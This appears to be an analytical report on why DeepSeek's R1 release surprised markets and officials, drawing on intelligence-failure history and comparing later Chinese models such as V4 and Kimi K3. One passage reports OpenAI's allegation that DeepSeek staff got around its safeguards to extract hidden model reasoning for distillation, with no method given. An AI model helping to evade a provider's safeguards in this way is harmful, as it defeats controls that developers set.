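There was public evidence of falling costs well before January. The AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. This is the price of running a model, which can fall faster than the cost of training one, but it shows how quickly the same level of ability was getting cheaper. Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Patel and colleagues report that it was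 considerably cheaper than R1 and scored higher on the three tests for which Google gave results, yet it got none of the attention. They still credit DeepSeek as the first to reach V3's combination of cost and ability. The trend gave reason to expect that some company would do this around the end of 2024, but not that the company would be Chinese, which Amodei thought was the real news.

### The missing yardstick

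Lennart Heim, who studies computing power at the American think tank RAND, was surprised that others were so surprised. In a podcast from the law and policy website Just Security in early February 2025, he blamed part of the reaction on American companies' secrecy. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the leading developers gradually stopped saying how large their models were, how they worked or what they cost. Researchers like Heim had to estimate how much computing power a model had used and work out the cost from that. When DeepSeek published its own figure, people had a precise number for one Chinese model but no "real comparison class" for it, and many concluded that computing power no longer mattered.

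The reaction to Amodei's essay supports Heim. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about the industry, wrote that he had never seen Sonnet's training cost shared anywhere. So Anthropic's rough figure, the most useful one for judging V3, became public two days after share prices fell. The AI Index also found that developers were disclosing less and less. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the few models from 2024 whose cost anyone could estimate.

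But the public did have some estimates to compare DeepSeek's figure with. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* estimated costs for up to 45 models, building on work for the 2024 AI Index. It put the computing for a leading model's final run at tens of millions of dollars or more, but not billions. A final-run figure also leaves out much of the cost. For models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up only 47 to 67% of the full development cost, even with the computing for experiments included.

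So American secrecy made the misreading easier, but careful readers could have avoided it. Heim's point applies best to journalists and investors who had a day or two to make sense of the number. They could find DeepSeek's figure in seconds, whereas American figures were either unknown or available only in specialist reports.

### Chips and total spending

DeepSeek never disclosed its total number of chips or its total spending. Patel and colleagues estimated at the end of January 2025 that it had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and two versions adapted for China, the H800 and the H20. They put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and were confident that more than $500 million of it had gone on chips, but published little about how they reached these figures. They also noted that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer,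 the hedge fund, which used some of them for trading.

The estimate soon circulated in several versions. Amodei had told interviewers that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which he later corrected. Heim and Huang mentioned a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. In April 2025, the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with China gave a total of at least 60,000. It took this from SemiAnalysis as well, so it is no independent confirmation. The extra 10,000 were A100s, an older type:

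| Chip | Estimated number | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, when High-Flyer bought them in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, in January 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No, never |

The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted". That is consistent with the combined total of A100s, H800s and H100s. But if the H800s arrived before the ban, as Amodei thought likely, only the 10,000 H100s would have been restricted when DeepSeek acquired them. Amodei reasoned that any H100s must have been smuggled. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls.

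As evidence of smuggling, the committee pointed to Singapore, which accounted for a large share of Nvidia's sales but received less than 2% of its shipments by value. It also said that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The Reuters report it cited has a more cautious headline, which refers to a fraud case that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. The US Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Smuggling is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but none of this establishes that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s or used any of them for V3 or R1.

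DeepSeek gave no official total, but evidence of its size was public before R1's release. In August 2024, engineers described the cluster of 10,000 A100s in a technical paper. A month earlier, according to the committee's notes, a Chinese business newspaper had reported that High-Flyer was putting an initial 3 billion yuan, or about $420 million, into its AI venture. Either report was reason to doubt that a $6 million company had built R1.

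The chips also help explain how V3 could be so cheap. Heim and Huang argue that DeepSeek probably needed a lot of computing power to find its efficient methods, because it found them by trial and error. The final run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the 50,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated. Others can now copy the methods without paying for the failed experiments, as DeepSeek had to.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

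In January 2025, OpenAI said only that there were "indications" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. By April, the House committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy leading American models, in breach of their terms of service. It said DeepSeek staff had used aliases, bought dozens of accounts and disguised the payments through international bank channels. American companies had told the committee they had "high confidence" in this.

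In a statement to the committee, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, which it normally hid from users. It said R1's reasoning had structures and phrases that resembled those of OpenAI's models. It also claimed that DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and rework training data.

OpenAI could see who used its service and how, so it was well placed to know whether its new competitor had cheated, but it also had an obvious interest in concluding that it had. The committee kept OpenAI's statement in its own files and published no account records or other data that outsiders could check. The models' similar phrasing is weak evidence, because text from OpenAI's models was common on the web by 2024 and any model trained on the web might pick up that phrasing.

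DeepSeek answered part of this in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. It said it had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately generated text. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. But it denied intentionally adding such material in the last phase of V3-Base's training.

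V3-Base's knowledge cut-off limits how much this indirect learning could explain. In the paper, DeepSeek gives the date as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. If that is right, V3-Base could not have learned o1's reasoning from the web, only the answers of earlier and weaker models. Those answers could still have helped, since DeepSeek suggests that worked solutions in the base model's training text gave reinforcement learning something to build on.

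This reply addresses only the base model, which leaves part of OpenAI's allegation unanswered. Extracted reasoning would be most useful in later stages, such as the worked examples that DeepSeek used to prepare R1. DeepSeek says it used its own models for those stages. For example, V3 compared pairs of answers to produce training data for one of the reward models. This account does not prove that nobody also used OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek has not released the data that might settle the question.

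DeepSeek would not have needed to distill OpenAI's models. It trained R1-Zero without any worked examples, and researchers in Hong Kong repeated the procedure on a small scale within days. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that several developers followed o1 with reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. DeepSeek may well have used OpenAI's outputs to save time or improve R1's style, but the evidence doesn't show that it needed them to build R1.

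### Would fuller disclosure have changed the reaction?

Publishing R1's $294,000 training cost in January would have been too late to make the release less surprising, and it would have further frightened people who were already frightened by $5.6 million. If DeepSeek had published it in December, it might have helped specialists see that a developer with a good base model could build a strong reasoning model cheaply. Amodei and Epoch AI worked that out in January without the figure.

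If DeepSeek had released V3's training data, outsiders could have checked how much R1's scores depended on test questions that resembled material in that data, but they would have had no better idea of when R1 was coming. DeepSeek says it searched the data for passages that matched test questions and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It admits that this method misses reworded questions.

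A full account of DeepSeek's chips and spending could have made a bigger difference. Biden's advisers followed the company but found it reassuring that Liang was short of advanced chips. If they had known DeepSeek might have 50,000 of them, they would probably have expected more from it. Investors would have had less reason to panic, because a company that had spent more than $1 billion on servers is poor evidence that AI no longer needs expensive hardware. Officials in charge of export controls would have been more alarmed, especially if some of the chips were smuggled.

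Proof of distillation would also have calmed investors, since it would have suggested that DeepSeek still depended on American models, but it could have reduced the surprise only if it had come before R1's release. Someone who knew in the autumn of 2024 that DeepSeek staff were extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models would have had good reason to expect a rival to o1. But everyone had equally good reason to expect one after R1-Lite-Preview came out that November.

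Disclosing most of what DeepSeek withheld would therefore have changed how people felt about R1 more than whether they expected it. Information about its chips is a partial exception, though public evidence already pointed to a large, well-funded company. Anthropic had the figure that would have best corrected the misreading of V3's cost, and could have published it in December.

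## Why are warnings missed when the evidence is public?

Governments often have good evidence of a coming attack and still fail to expect it. Scholars have studied this problem since the 1960s as strategic surprise, an event that overturns decision-makers' planning assumptions and forces a major response. Most of their cases are wars, in which an enemy was hiding its preparations. DeepSeek was a company advertising its product, so their explanations only partly apply to it.

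### Signals and noise

The classic study is Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), about Japan's attack on the American naval base there on 7 December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes at the time, and Wohlstetter asked how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. In her terms, borrowed from communications engineering, a signal is evidence of what is about to happen, and noise is everything that arrives with it and points elsewhere or nowhere. She concluded that the Americans had plenty of signals but too much noise to pick them out. The signals looked obvious once they knew what had happened.

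Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, gives several examples from the weeks before and the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. On 27 November the US Navy warned that Japanese forces seemed ready for a "sudden aggressive move in any direction". Its analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on British Malaya. When Japan's aircraft carriers stopped using their radios, an intelligence officer assumed that they were still in home waters. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators detected aircraft approaching the island, and the officer on duty told them that these were American bombers. Each explanation was plausible on its own. Yet American war games had opened with a Japanese carrier attack on Pearl Harbor, and a year before the attack an admiral in Hawaii had warned of an air strike there.

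In December 2024, the signals about DeepSeek were the November preview, V3's weights and the mention of R1 in the V3 report. There was also plenty of noise, as other Chinese companies also claimed to have caught up and OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December, six days before DeepSeek released V3. An official who followed both announcements could reasonably have concluded that the American lead was growing.

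But noise is a weaker excuse for missing R1 than for missing Pearl Harbor. Japan had created some of the noise by changing its radio call signs and sending false messages. Nobody in Hawaii could easily check where the radio-silent carriers were, whereas an official who wondered whether V3 was any good could have asked a programmer to try it.

### Disbelief

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts blamed major intelligence failures mainly on the psychology of leaders rather than on analysts, because people in authority "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". His book *Surprise Attack* applies the same idea to Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars. He thought such failures were inevitable, however the intelligence agencies were reorganised.

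Dismissing warnings is often sensible, because most of them are wrong. Betts repeats a story about a man who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year colleagues predicted war, he disagreed each time, and he was "only wrong twice". People who give a false alarm also lose influence. Israeli commanders thought an Egyptian attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt did attack. Betts heard from another scholar that the chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost so much credibility in May that he could not persuade his colleagues in the autumn.

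Michael Handel studied intelligence failures in Israel and elsewhere. In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977), he argued that having more information does not necessarily help. He also described what Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, calls the risk paradox. The riskier an attack is, the less its victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes.

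Wirtz applies this to the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier and dismissed it as unrealistic. Its officers were right that Hamas could not defeat an Israeli army that was ready to fight, but they failed to ask what Hamas could do before the army responded.

American officials may have made a similar mistake about DeepSeek. They were right that Chinese companies had fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, and would probably lose a contest of scale. But DeepSeek only had to match an existing model, which took far less computing.

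The risk paradox itself does not apply to R1, because Hamas needed Israel to be unprepared, while R1 would have been just as good if officials in Washington had expected it.

### Four conditions for surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin, two fellows at Stanford's Hoover Institution, have applied this literature to DeepSeek. Their *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (2026) lists four conditions that can contribute to a surprise: deception, an assumption that the event cannot happen, preoccupation with other matters, and barriers within and between organisations.

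There is little sign of deception. DeepSeek's silence about its chips and any secret use of OpenAI's models may have led outsiders to underestimate the company. But DeepSeek had announced its plans in November, whereas a company trying to deceive others would have wanted them to believe that nothing was coming.

A much better explanation is that people assumed China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that R1 overturned this belief, which rested partly on American spending. Calvello, in Institutional Investor, repeats a Bloomberg story about the head of a prominent AI company. Asked at a private dinner in 2024 what protected his company from its competitors, he replied that nobody else had raised the billions of dollars he had. But a leaked Google document had already argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had any protection from competitors.

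The belief also rested on export controls, and officials seem to have misjudged their timing. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips the controls did not cover until they were tightened in 2023. V3 was therefore evidence that the tighter rules had not worked yet, not that they would fail. The United States was ahead by months, but people had planned as if it were ahead by years.

Stereotypes may also have contributed. Northridge's declassified CIA essay *Pearl Harbor* considers how national stereotypes and wishful thinking influence intelligence officers. The reporter Viola Zhou admitted to holding a mild modern stereotype, that China's best scientists end up in America.

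A strong belief can delay a correct conclusion even in someone who reads everything. As an invented example, suppose that in October 2024 one official thought there was a 5% chance that a Chinese company was within a few months of the best American models, and another thought the chance was 25%. Suppose also that each of DeepSeek's next three releases was four times as likely if this was true as if it was false. By Bayes' rule, each release then multiplies both officials' odds by four.

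| After | Official who began at 5% | Official who began at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview, November | 17% | 57% |
| V3, December | 46% | 84% |
| R1, January | 77% | 96% |

Both officials read the same material and reasoned correctly. At New Year, one was fairly sure that China was close behind, while the other still thought it slightly more likely that China was further behind. The calculation treats each release as separate evidence, but all three came from DeepSeek. Someone who suspected the company of exaggerating should have changed their mind more slowly, at least until others had tested the models.

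Langan Riekhof and Lin also blame a failure of imagination. They say China specialists did not consider that engineers short of advanced chips might tailor their software to the chips they had. This is an old technique that had gone out of fashion as computing got cheaper. Their account fairly describes part of what DeepSeek did, but the methods were already in its papers, so nobody had to imagine them.

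Distraction explains less than one might expect. The Biden White House was paying close attention to Chinese AI, even though the change of administration and the holidays must have distracted many officials. On 13 January, a week before R1 came out, it announced a new rule on worldwide exports of AI chips. It may have missed the warnings because it was watching chips more closely than models.

Israel made a similar mistake in 1973. According to Copple, its intelligence services had an informal checklist, known as "the Concept", under which Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep into Israel from the air and had enough Scud missiles to deter a counter-attack. The head of military intelligence therefore watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had decided that it would lose too many aircraft in an air attack, and it sent ground forces across the Suez Canal instead.

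Organisational barriers were part of the reason. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute policymakers' surprise to a lack of regular contact with researchers in universities and industry. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence of who had been meeting whom. They rely on the podcast by Economy and Zegart for the shock in Washington, so their account is not independent evidence of it.

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that surprise includes contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). This explains the DeepSeek case better than secrecy does, because no one had a reason to keep DeepSeek's papers secret. At Pearl Harbor, by contrast, the Navy did not share its war warning with Army intelligence because it had orders to protect its sources. In DeepSeek's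 case, the Commerce Department dealt with chips, the intelligence agencies mainly with traditional threats, and the White House's AI staff with policy. It is not clear that testing a new Chinese model was anyone's job.

### A chain of warning

According to Copple's summary, the strategist Thomas Mahnken describes four stages at which a warning can fail. An intelligence service may miss the evidence of an enemy's action, analysts may misinterpret it, leaders may decide not to act, or they may take the wrong action.

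The chain can be adapted to DeepSeek by ending it with belief rather than action. The probabilities below are invented. Each is the chance that the warning gets through a stage, given that it got through the previous ones.

| Stage | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The information is public | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Someone in government reads it | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| That person understands it | 0.6 | 0.54 |
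| That person passes it up | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| A senior official believes it | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The warning succeeds about 8% of the time, even though the information is fully public and someone almost always reads it. Ensuring that someone reads it would raise that only to 9%, while doubling the chance that the reader passes it to a superior would raise it to 16%.

More readers would help, but only up to a point. If ten offices each had a separate 8% chance, at least one would succeed about 57% of the time. But if all ten reported to the same senior official, who had a 50% chance of believing any of them, the chance would be about 41%, and adding more offices could never raise it above 50%.

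People can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, but Copple notes that the invasion surprised Germany and France because they did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious.

A warning can also partly succeed. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) proposes judging separately, and by degree, how well analysts understood the threat, how well the warning was passed on, and how receptive leaders were. The Biden White House, whose staff had read DeepSeek's papers, probably did well on understanding the threat.

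The weakest stage in DeepSeek's case was probably passing the information up, since Biden's advisers had apparently seen nothing alarming to report.

### The Soviet bomb, Sputnik and Huawei's chip

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 without announcing it. The United States found out because its aircraft picked up radioactive debris. A CIA memorandum from July 1948 had given mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one, so the test came about four years before the most probable date and one year before the earliest. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite this memorandum but say that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, which seems too much.

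The Soviet bomb programme was secret, and that mattered a great deal. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) attributes the programme's unexpected speed partly to Soviet spies, who had stolen atomic secrets from Los Alamos. In the invented example, lowering the chance of obtaining the information from 1.0 to 0.2 would cut the warning's chance of success to less than 2%. So openness did make R1 easier to foresee than the bomb, even though most officials did not foresee it.

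Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is closer to R1. The Soviet Union had said since 1955 that it intended to launch a satellite, and in June 1957 a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs published the frequencies on which it would transmit. *Pravda*'s announcement on 5 October 1957, reprinted by Nebraska Studies, repeated that the launch was meant to contribute to the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme. However, the Soviet Union did not disclose the launch date in advance, and had said it would announce a launch only after the satellite was safely in orbit.

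American intelligence forecast Sputnik's launch quite accurately. It estimated in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so before the end of that year, according to the South China Morning Post. After the launch, CIA director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that it had not come as a surprise. He mentioned an estimate that had put the earliest date in November 1957, about a month after the actual launch.

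The CIA's *Sputnik* (2017), a notice about newly released documents, says that the launch stunned the public and the press but not the government. Vince Houghton, an intelligence historian, was somewhat sceptical, telling Code and Dagger in *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that agencies sometimes produce such documents to protect themselves. His concern is a good reason to distrust an account written after the launch, but it does not apply to forecasts from 1955 and March 1957.

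Houghton also suggested that President Eisenhower misjudged the public reaction because he was so well informed. Eisenhower knew that the Soviet Union had launched first for reasons more political than technical, and knowing this may have "ironically blinded him" to how the launch would look. Something similar may have happened to Biden's advisers. They knew that V3 was a good model at a plausible price, which made it harder to imagine people treating it as a catastrophe.

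The Sputnik comparison is wrong about what was new. No country had put a satellite into orbit before Sputnik, but R1 did roughly what o1 had been doing since the autumn. The rocket that launched Sputnik also suggested that the Soviet Union would soon be able to hit American cities, and the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* describes "for the first time, a general sense of US vulnerability to Soviet attack". R1 did not make any country newly vulnerable in that way. The news was that a Chinese company had built such a model cheaply and was giving it away. Unlike the Soviet rocket, R1 was available to American companies, which could download and use it the same day.

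Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone is an example closer to DeepSeek-R1 in time and subject. The Chinese company began selling it at the end of August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart, found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process, which was more advanced than the export controls were supposed to allow.

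TechInsights had reported in July 2022 that it had found an earlier 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in a bitcoin-mining machine. In July 2023, Reuters reported that research firms expected Huawei to return to 5G phones that year with chips made by SMIC. A reader of these reports could have expected roughly this phone, though with less confidence than a reader of DeepSeek's papers could have expected R1. A mining chip is much simpler than a phone processor, and nobody outside China knew how many good chips SMIC could produce. Raimondo told Congress that September that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips in large numbers.

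Huawei also said very little about the processor when it launched the phone, whereas DeepSeek published papers and weights. The phone should have made officials less sure that export controls would hold Chinese companies back as much as they hoped, but R1 still surprised them 17 months later.

### Did DeepSeek mean to surprise anyone?

Langan Riekhof and Lin write that in most cases of strategic surprise the perpetrator "intended to catch the rival unaware or off guard and had malicious intent". Their examples are Japan at Pearl Harbor, the Soviet Union with Sputnik, al-Qaeda, Hamas, and China with DeepSeek.

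The idea that the surprise was deliberate fits DeepSeek badly. A company that wanted to catch its rivals off guard would not have advertised its plans two months early. DeepSeek also didn't need surprise to succeed, since it wanted developers to know about its models and use them. The release on Trump's inauguration day is the best evidence of intent, but it is weak because the date also had ordinary explanations. Listing "China" as the perpetrator also assumes, without cited evidence, that the state planned the release.

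Sputnik is also a doubtful example, because the Soviet Union had discussed its plans openly. Elsewhere, Langan Riekhof and Lin describe the evidence about DeepSeek as public, and they accept that technology can cause a strategic surprise without anyone intending it. They also place DeepSeek and Sputnik among surprises that happen because the surprised party expected something else. That description requires no malicious perpetrator and fits R1 much better.

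## Did later Chinese models cause the same surprise?

If investors and officials reacted late to R1 because they were not watching Chinese AI developers, they should have reacted differently to later models, since R1 gave them a strong reason to start watching. They should have reacted within a day or so to a model that revealed something new, and hardly at all to one that only confirmed public information. Another week-long delay, or a large fall in share prices over facts that had been public for months, would be evidence against this explanation.

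This prediction is fairly easy to satisfy, because rival explanations lead to it too. Investors who had read the V3 report but doubted it would have found the next Chinese claim easier to believe after R1. Those who had been waiting for others to sell could have acted together more easily once everyone knew the phrase "DeepSeek moment". A prompt reaction to later models therefore can't prove that inattention caused the delay in January 2025, though a slow one would have counted against that explanation.

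Many Chinese models followed R1. Taboga mentions four from 2025 alone: Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, MiniMax's M2, and GLM-4.5 from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. That November, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several tests. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) reports that within days it was the most popular model among developers on Hugging Face and people were debating whether it was another DeepSeek moment.

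A typical model release does not send AI shares down. Borri and colleagues studied 36 releases from developers outside the leading group. Over the release day and the next five trading days, shares in the companies most exposed to AI did about 1% better than shares in the least exposed. They list two dates for R1, its launch and its "market recognition" a week later.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek announced a preview of V4, its next flagship model, on 24 April 2026, hours after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 (Liu, 2026, *China's DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release*). V4 came in two sizes, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, and could take in a million tokens at once. DeepSeek had adapted it to run on Huawei chips, but reports differ on whether it was also trained on them. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it was, while The Standard wrote that the company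 had not disclosed which chips it used for training.

Some Chinese shares moved the same day. In Hong Kong, MiniMax closed down 9.4% and Zhipu 9.1%, according to the investor site Futu, while SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, closed up 10%. Markets elsewhere reacted little. The following Monday, stock markets in South Korea and Taiwan reached new highs, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that the announcement "followed a rather predictable path", because industry and universities had by then widely explored methods for making models more efficient. He thought share prices already reflected investors' expectation that new competitors would emerge.

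This roughly matches the prediction, but V4 was also less impressive for its time than R1. Reuters noted that it ranked among the leading open-weight models in independent tests but did not clearly beat its rivals. An unremarkable model would have had little effect on the market even if investors had not been paying attention to Chinese AI.

DeepSeek's V4 seems to have been more widely anticipated than R1. Enthusiasts had looked forward to R1, but most fund managers had probably never heard of it before its release. By April 2026, the financial press was calling V4 "long-awaited".

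Reuters also cited analysts who said R1 caused a shock partly because American technology shares were so expensive and investors expected a few companies to stay dominant. Reuters said these conditions no longer existed. That is doubtful for share prices, given the new highs in Asia. Less than three months later, the release of another Chinese model coincided with a sharp fall.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet, although Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, ranked it third on its overall index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ji and Pedone reported in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that Moonshot acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience"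 between K3 and those two models.

Taboga says markets reacted to K3 almost immediately. In his figures, from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July, the Nasdaq 100 lost 3.1%, compared with 3.0% after R1 in January 2025, and the S&P 500 lost 1.5% both times. But Nvidia lost only 4.6%, about a quarter of its earlier fall. The largest losses in his comparison were at two Chinese developers, Zhipu (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%).

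He explains the difference by what each model revealed about costs. R1 suggested that developers might need far fewer chips, whereas Moonshot made no comparable claim about cheap training and charged much more for K3 than Chinese companies usually did. These are Taboga's figures for prices per million output tokens, and for the total cost of putting each model through Artificial Analysis's tests:

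| Model | Developer | Output price | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | $4.40 | $712 |

K3 cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that running the tests cost only 29% less. R1 had undercut o1 by far more. In Taboga's view, the news in July was that the market had gained another credible supplier at existing prices.

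Kimi K3 was bad for companies in the same position as Moonshot. Before its release, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax's M3 was the only open model that could take in both images and video. K3 outscored GLM-5.2 and could process images. Zhipu and MiniMax also had little other business to rely on, while Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models alongside large established businesses, saw their shares fall only 0.7% and 1.3%. The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment* reports a similar explanation from Goldman Sachs, that investors doubted any Chinese developer could stay ahead for long.

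Market reactions to other releases support this account. On 6 July, Zhipu's shares fell by as much as 16.2% after Tencent released its Hy3 model, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型公司智谱股价跌幅一度扩大至16.2%* (2026). IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reported that both companies' shares fell sharply again in October, when Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro. Investors in both companies were evidently watching competitors closely.

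But the contrast with January 2025 may partly reflect when the companies' shares began trading. Zhipu did not list until January 2026, and Taboga has no January 2025 figure for MiniMax either. R1 might have pushed both share prices down just as much if the shares had been trading then.

### How much of the July fall was due to K3?

Daily figures show that a good part of the fall in Taboga's window may have had other causes.

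| Share or index | 16 July | 17 July | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −2.4% | −2.2% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.5% | −2.1% | −6.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.5% | −1.4% | −2.9% |
| Zhipu | −9.2% | −28.5% | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | −1.8% | −15.6% | −17.1% |

The closing figures for Zhipu and MiniMax on 17 July come from TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Their figures for 16 July, and Alphabet's for 17 July, follow from the other two columns.

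Nvidia lost slightly more on Thursday than on Friday. AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026), an Associated Press report on Thursday's trading, does not mention K3. It says AI shares had been under pressure for weeks because investors thought they had become too expensive. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) adds a cause that Taboga does not list, Google's reported delay of its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, which sent Alphabet down and set off wider selling. K3 may have affected the last hours of American trading on Thursday, but these reports show little sign of it.

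By Friday K3 was being widely discussed, but there was also other news. The United States had launched more airstrikes on Iran, oil prices jumped, and Netflix fell 7.3% after a cautious forecast. The main index of American chip shares ended the day 20% below its recent peak, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). Taboga puts the index's loss over the two days at 5.8%, so it must already have been about 15% below the peak when his window opened. WPLG's *Slumping AI stocks drag Wall Street lower* (2026), another Associated Press report, says that K3 "further shook up markets", which seems fair. As with R1, Taboga does not try to separate the model's effect from that of other news.

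The evidence is clearer for the Chinese developers. *China's Moonshot AI launched its largest model ever* (Tolomia, 2026) reported during trading on 17 July that Zhipu's fall that day was its largest since listing. But the two-day figures exaggerate K3's effect on these companies. Zhipu was already down 7% at 9:26 a.m. on 16 July, apparently before K3 came out, according to 每日经济新闻. Taboga's measurements also start from 15 July, when news that DeepSeek planned to list its own shares had lifted Zhipu by almost 9% and MiniMax by almost 15%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). If those gains lasted until the close, MiniMax ended the week only about 5% below its level on 14 July.

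The delay shrank from a week after R1 to about a day after K3. Greater attention is one likely reason, but outside testing had also become faster. On the day of the release, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported blind comparisons in which developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for designing the visible part of websites. Artificial Analysis published its ranking the next day. Investors who distrusted Moonshot's own figures therefore had independent results within a day.

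Two or three cases are too few to show much. Commentators singled out K3 because share prices fell when it appeared, so comparing it with R1 leaves out the many Chinese models that caused no notable reaction. A fairer test would include every major Chinese release since January 2025, measure share prices over a period chosen in advance, and adjust for movements in the wider market.

### Why did K3 move prices if people were watching?

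Attentive investors still react to news, only sooner, and the size of their reaction depends on how likely they thought the event was. Suppose a developer is worth $100 a share if it stays ahead of its Chinese rivals this year and $50 if one of them overtakes it. Two groups of investors may have read everything available and still disagree about the chance of that happening. Those who put it at 30% will pay $85 a share and lose 41% if the developer is overtaken, while those who put it at 80% will pay $60 and lose 17%.

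K3 seems to have come sooner than well-informed people expected. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Anthropic's Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months. Elon Musk had suggested that it might happen by the first quarter of 2027. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said that K3 took the American technology industry "by surprise", and Axios described developers as stunned. In January 2025, by contrast, people who worked in AI were the least surprised. Amodei had noticed V3 when it came out, so inattention to Chinese research probably doesn't explain his forecast about K3.

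This second surprise therefore looks more like a forecasting error about the pace of progress than a result of inattention. Some of the evidence for a faster pace was public, though. Taboga notes that before K3 came out, GLM-5.2 was only about five points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's index.

Doubts about China's ability also persisted. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) says that K3 challenged the view that American chip restrictions would hold back Chinese AI, although R1 had challenged it 18 months earlier. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, said that China's AI industry was "probably much better than people thought". The press also repeated that K3 matched the best American models at "a fraction of the cost", a phrase that fitted R1 far better. Some of the selling may have come from people who were watching for the next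 DeepSeek and assumed K3 was it before checking the price. TNW's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* argues that investors were by then ready to sell before examining the news.

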